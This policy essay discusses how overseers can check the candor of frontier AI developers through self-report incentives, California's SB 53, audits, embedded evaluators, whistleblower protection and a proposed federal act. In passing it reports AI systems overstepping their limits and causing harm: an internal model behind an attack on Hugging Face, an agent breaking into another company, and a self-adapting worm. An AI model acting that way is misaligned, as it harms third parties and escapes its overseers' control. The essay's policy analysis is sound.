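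Credit for self-reporting can change that calculation. Under its Audit Policy, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days, corrects it promptly and meets several other conditions. If the company meets every condition except the one about systematic checks, the EPA reduces the punitive part by 75%. The EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, and it gives no credit for repeat violations or those that caused serious harm.

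Toffel and Short found that companies improved after reporting their own violations. This makes self-reports a good sign, but it doesn't show that the credit for reporting persuaded anyone to report. Their earlier paper, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), tested that more directly and found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. Leniency and the fear of getting caught both seem to help. Most of the violations were much more routine than an AI agent breaking into another company, so the effect on AI developers could be smaller.

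An overseer needs both to lower the cost of incidents that developers report promptly and to penalize concealment. Suppose an incident costs a developer $9 million in fines and extra supervision once the overseer learns of it, and that a third of hidden incidents come to light. Reporting then costs $9 million and hiding costs $3 million on average, so a developer that cares only about money will hide the incident. To make hiding more expensive than reporting, the overseer would have to add a penalty of more than $18 million for concealment. If it also halves the cost of an incident for developers that report promptly, an extra penalty of just over $4.5 million is enough.

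The overseer can't control all the costs. If publicity and lawsuits add $6 million whenever an incident becomes known, the concealment penalty has to exceed $16.5 million even with the discount. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Legislators lowered the cap from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. Unless the state could count one concealment as several violations, the cap would be too low in every version of this example.

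GovAI recommends that governments try out safe harbors, which protect a company from some of the consequences of a candid, early report. American pilots already have one. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation to a NASA-run program within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. A version for AI could protect a developer from fines over an incident it reported promptly, but victims could still sue, and the developer would still have to fix the fault. The protection would end if the report turned out to be false. SB 53's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements gives weaker protection.

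GovAI also wants developers to report near misses, events that could easily have become incidents. Hoefer notes that voluntary federal guidance published in October sets up channels for sharing them. An overseer should never count a promptly reported near miss against a developer, because these are the reports a developer can most easily leave out.

Developers can also protect their records by promising less. Chan warns that pressure to show that models follow their specs could lead developers to write vaguer specs or leave out behavior they find hard to control. To limit this, an overseer could ask every developer the same questions and record a blank or evasive answer as an omission. A developer would then gain little by publishing a shorter safety report.

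### What California's law could supply

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) is the most detailed guide to carrying out SB 53. It describes a bargain in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The researchers, led by Scott Singer, say that California's early choices, such as how detailed safety frameworks must be and how officials should sort through information about incidents, will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They also say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

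So far, oversight has relied more on trust than on verification. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Officials have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. These are also the main sources of today's candor records, which is one reason the records are so patchy.

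Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. Officials could compare these summaries with the companies' public statements and record any important differences without publishing the confidential details.

METR made a comparison of this kind at Anthropic. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, and it had shown METR the private version, so this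 wasn't concealment. But the public statement was more reassuring than the private report, and readers had no way to discover the difference.

The Carnegie report's contributors have ties to several sides of the debate. Since working on it, one writer has joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services. Dean Ball, who advised on the report and co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers as companies, has joined OpenAI.

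### Auditors and resident evaluators

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a more regular system of checks. Outside auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and would examine the whole organization as well as its models. They would review the developer thoroughly at intervals, and again after major events such as a new release or a serious incident. Each conclusion would lapse when its assumptions stopped being true.

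The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they have more access and rely less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An overseer could use a candor record to decide which level a developer needs, but auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

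Auditors can also fail, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a body to oversee auditors, and standard terms that would stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency. Some contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, nonprofit or commercial evaluators that could gain work from it, but that doesn't make the safeguards less sensible.

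Developers have begun to give independent evaluators inside access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had employee-like access to the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the narrower agreements that OpenAI then made in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explain some of the terms.

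| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can't veto a report but can redact non-public information, including the evidence behind METR's conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, but Apollo can explain the limits on its work |
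| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious gap, because an internal model was behind most of July's attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found a similar danger in such a model, it could not tell the public, though it would give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which would be useful evidence for a candor record.

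Resident evaluators are still much better placed than outsiders who test a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to benefit from this conclusion, but the dates support it.

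OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought OpenAI seemed to be backing away from the promise. It is too early to call the promise broken, because Transluce expects a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

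These evaluators also depend on the companies' goodwill. In its report on four developers earlier in 2026, METR acknowledged that it needs good working relationships with companies and that this influenced the design of the exercise. For example, it offered the developers a "silent exit option", apparently a way to withdraw without publicity. An overseer should not allow silent exits, because a developer's decision to withdraw is worth knowing about.

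Nobody has settled how to pay for this work either. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the companies they evaluate, but an evaluator would find it hard to criticize its partner in a program of that size.

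### Whistleblowers

A tip from an insider is only an allegation, but it lets an overseer ask the developer a question whose answer the overseer may already know. If the developer answers fully, its candor record improves. If it denies something that the overseer later confirms from the developer's own logs, the overseer has proof of concealment that doesn't depend on the insider's word.

SB 53 protects too few of the people who could provide such tips. Its special protections leave out contractors, consultants, outside auditors and employees whose work doesn't directly concern serious safety risks, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but legislators removed them. That now looks like a mistake, because the incidents at Anthropic and Meta involved outside testing companies,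 whose staff could have been the first to notice something wrong. Resident evaluators also seem to lack protection if they discover something their host doesn't want reported.

The penalty for retaliation is also trivial for a large developer. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts it at $10,000 per violation. It adds that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, so a whistleblower may take a large risk without achieving much.

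### The SAFE AI Act

A federal law could fill some of these gaps. On November 19, 2026, two House Democrats and a House Republican released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks of developers' work. The bill would also create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could adopt stricter rules.

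If the final bill makes the outside checks compulsory, then unlike METR and Transluce, evaluators would not need a developer's invitation, and a developer could not end the arrangement after a critical report. The sponsors have released only an outline and are still asking for comments, so they have time to add credit for prompt self-reports and heavier penalties for hiding an incident than for having one.

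### Objections

An overseer can measure how candid each frontier developer is, even though there are so few of them that it is nearly impossible to test whether candor predicts failures among them. One developer may make hundreds of checkable statements in a year, and an auditor who checks 100 of them can estimate fairly well how often the developer leaves out something important. The overseer can use that estimate to decide how far to trust the developer's next report, but not to calculate how much more likely its next model is to cause a disaster.

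Political misuse is a more worrying problem. A government could search for omissions at a company it dislikes and ignore them at one it favors, or rivals could keep sending it allegations. The overseer should therefore publish its criteria in advance, apply them to every developer, show each one the evidence against it and allow appeals to someone independent. It should not follow the example of FINRA, which refused to show Spartan Capital its formula. Fixed rules are easier to evade than an official's judgment, so it makes sense to allow more discretion over inspections, where mistakes do little harm, and much less over refusals. These safeguards would not stop a government that was willing to ignore them.

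An overseer should not mistake a newcomer's lack of a record for a good record. Treating newcomers most leniently would give a developer with a bad record a reason to move its work to a new company, while treating them most harshly would reduce competition for established developers. The fairest approach is to assume that a newcomer is about as candid as the average developer, check more of its early statements and look at how its senior managers behaved at earlier companies.

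Some dangerous uses of AI involve no developer that an overseer could question. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a demonstration at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models running on local computers powered a worm that changed its strategy as it spread. They argue for independent incident reporting, which would not rely on developers to come forward. Overseers could also compare reports from victims and security researchers with developers' own accounts.

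A clean candor record could still make an overseer complacent. To guard against this, the overseer should give a developer no credit for statements that nobody has checked against internal data. Even a developer with a well-tested record should get lighter checks only on its paperwork. Its models need the same safety tests as everyone else's, because an honest developer can be wrong about what its model will do.
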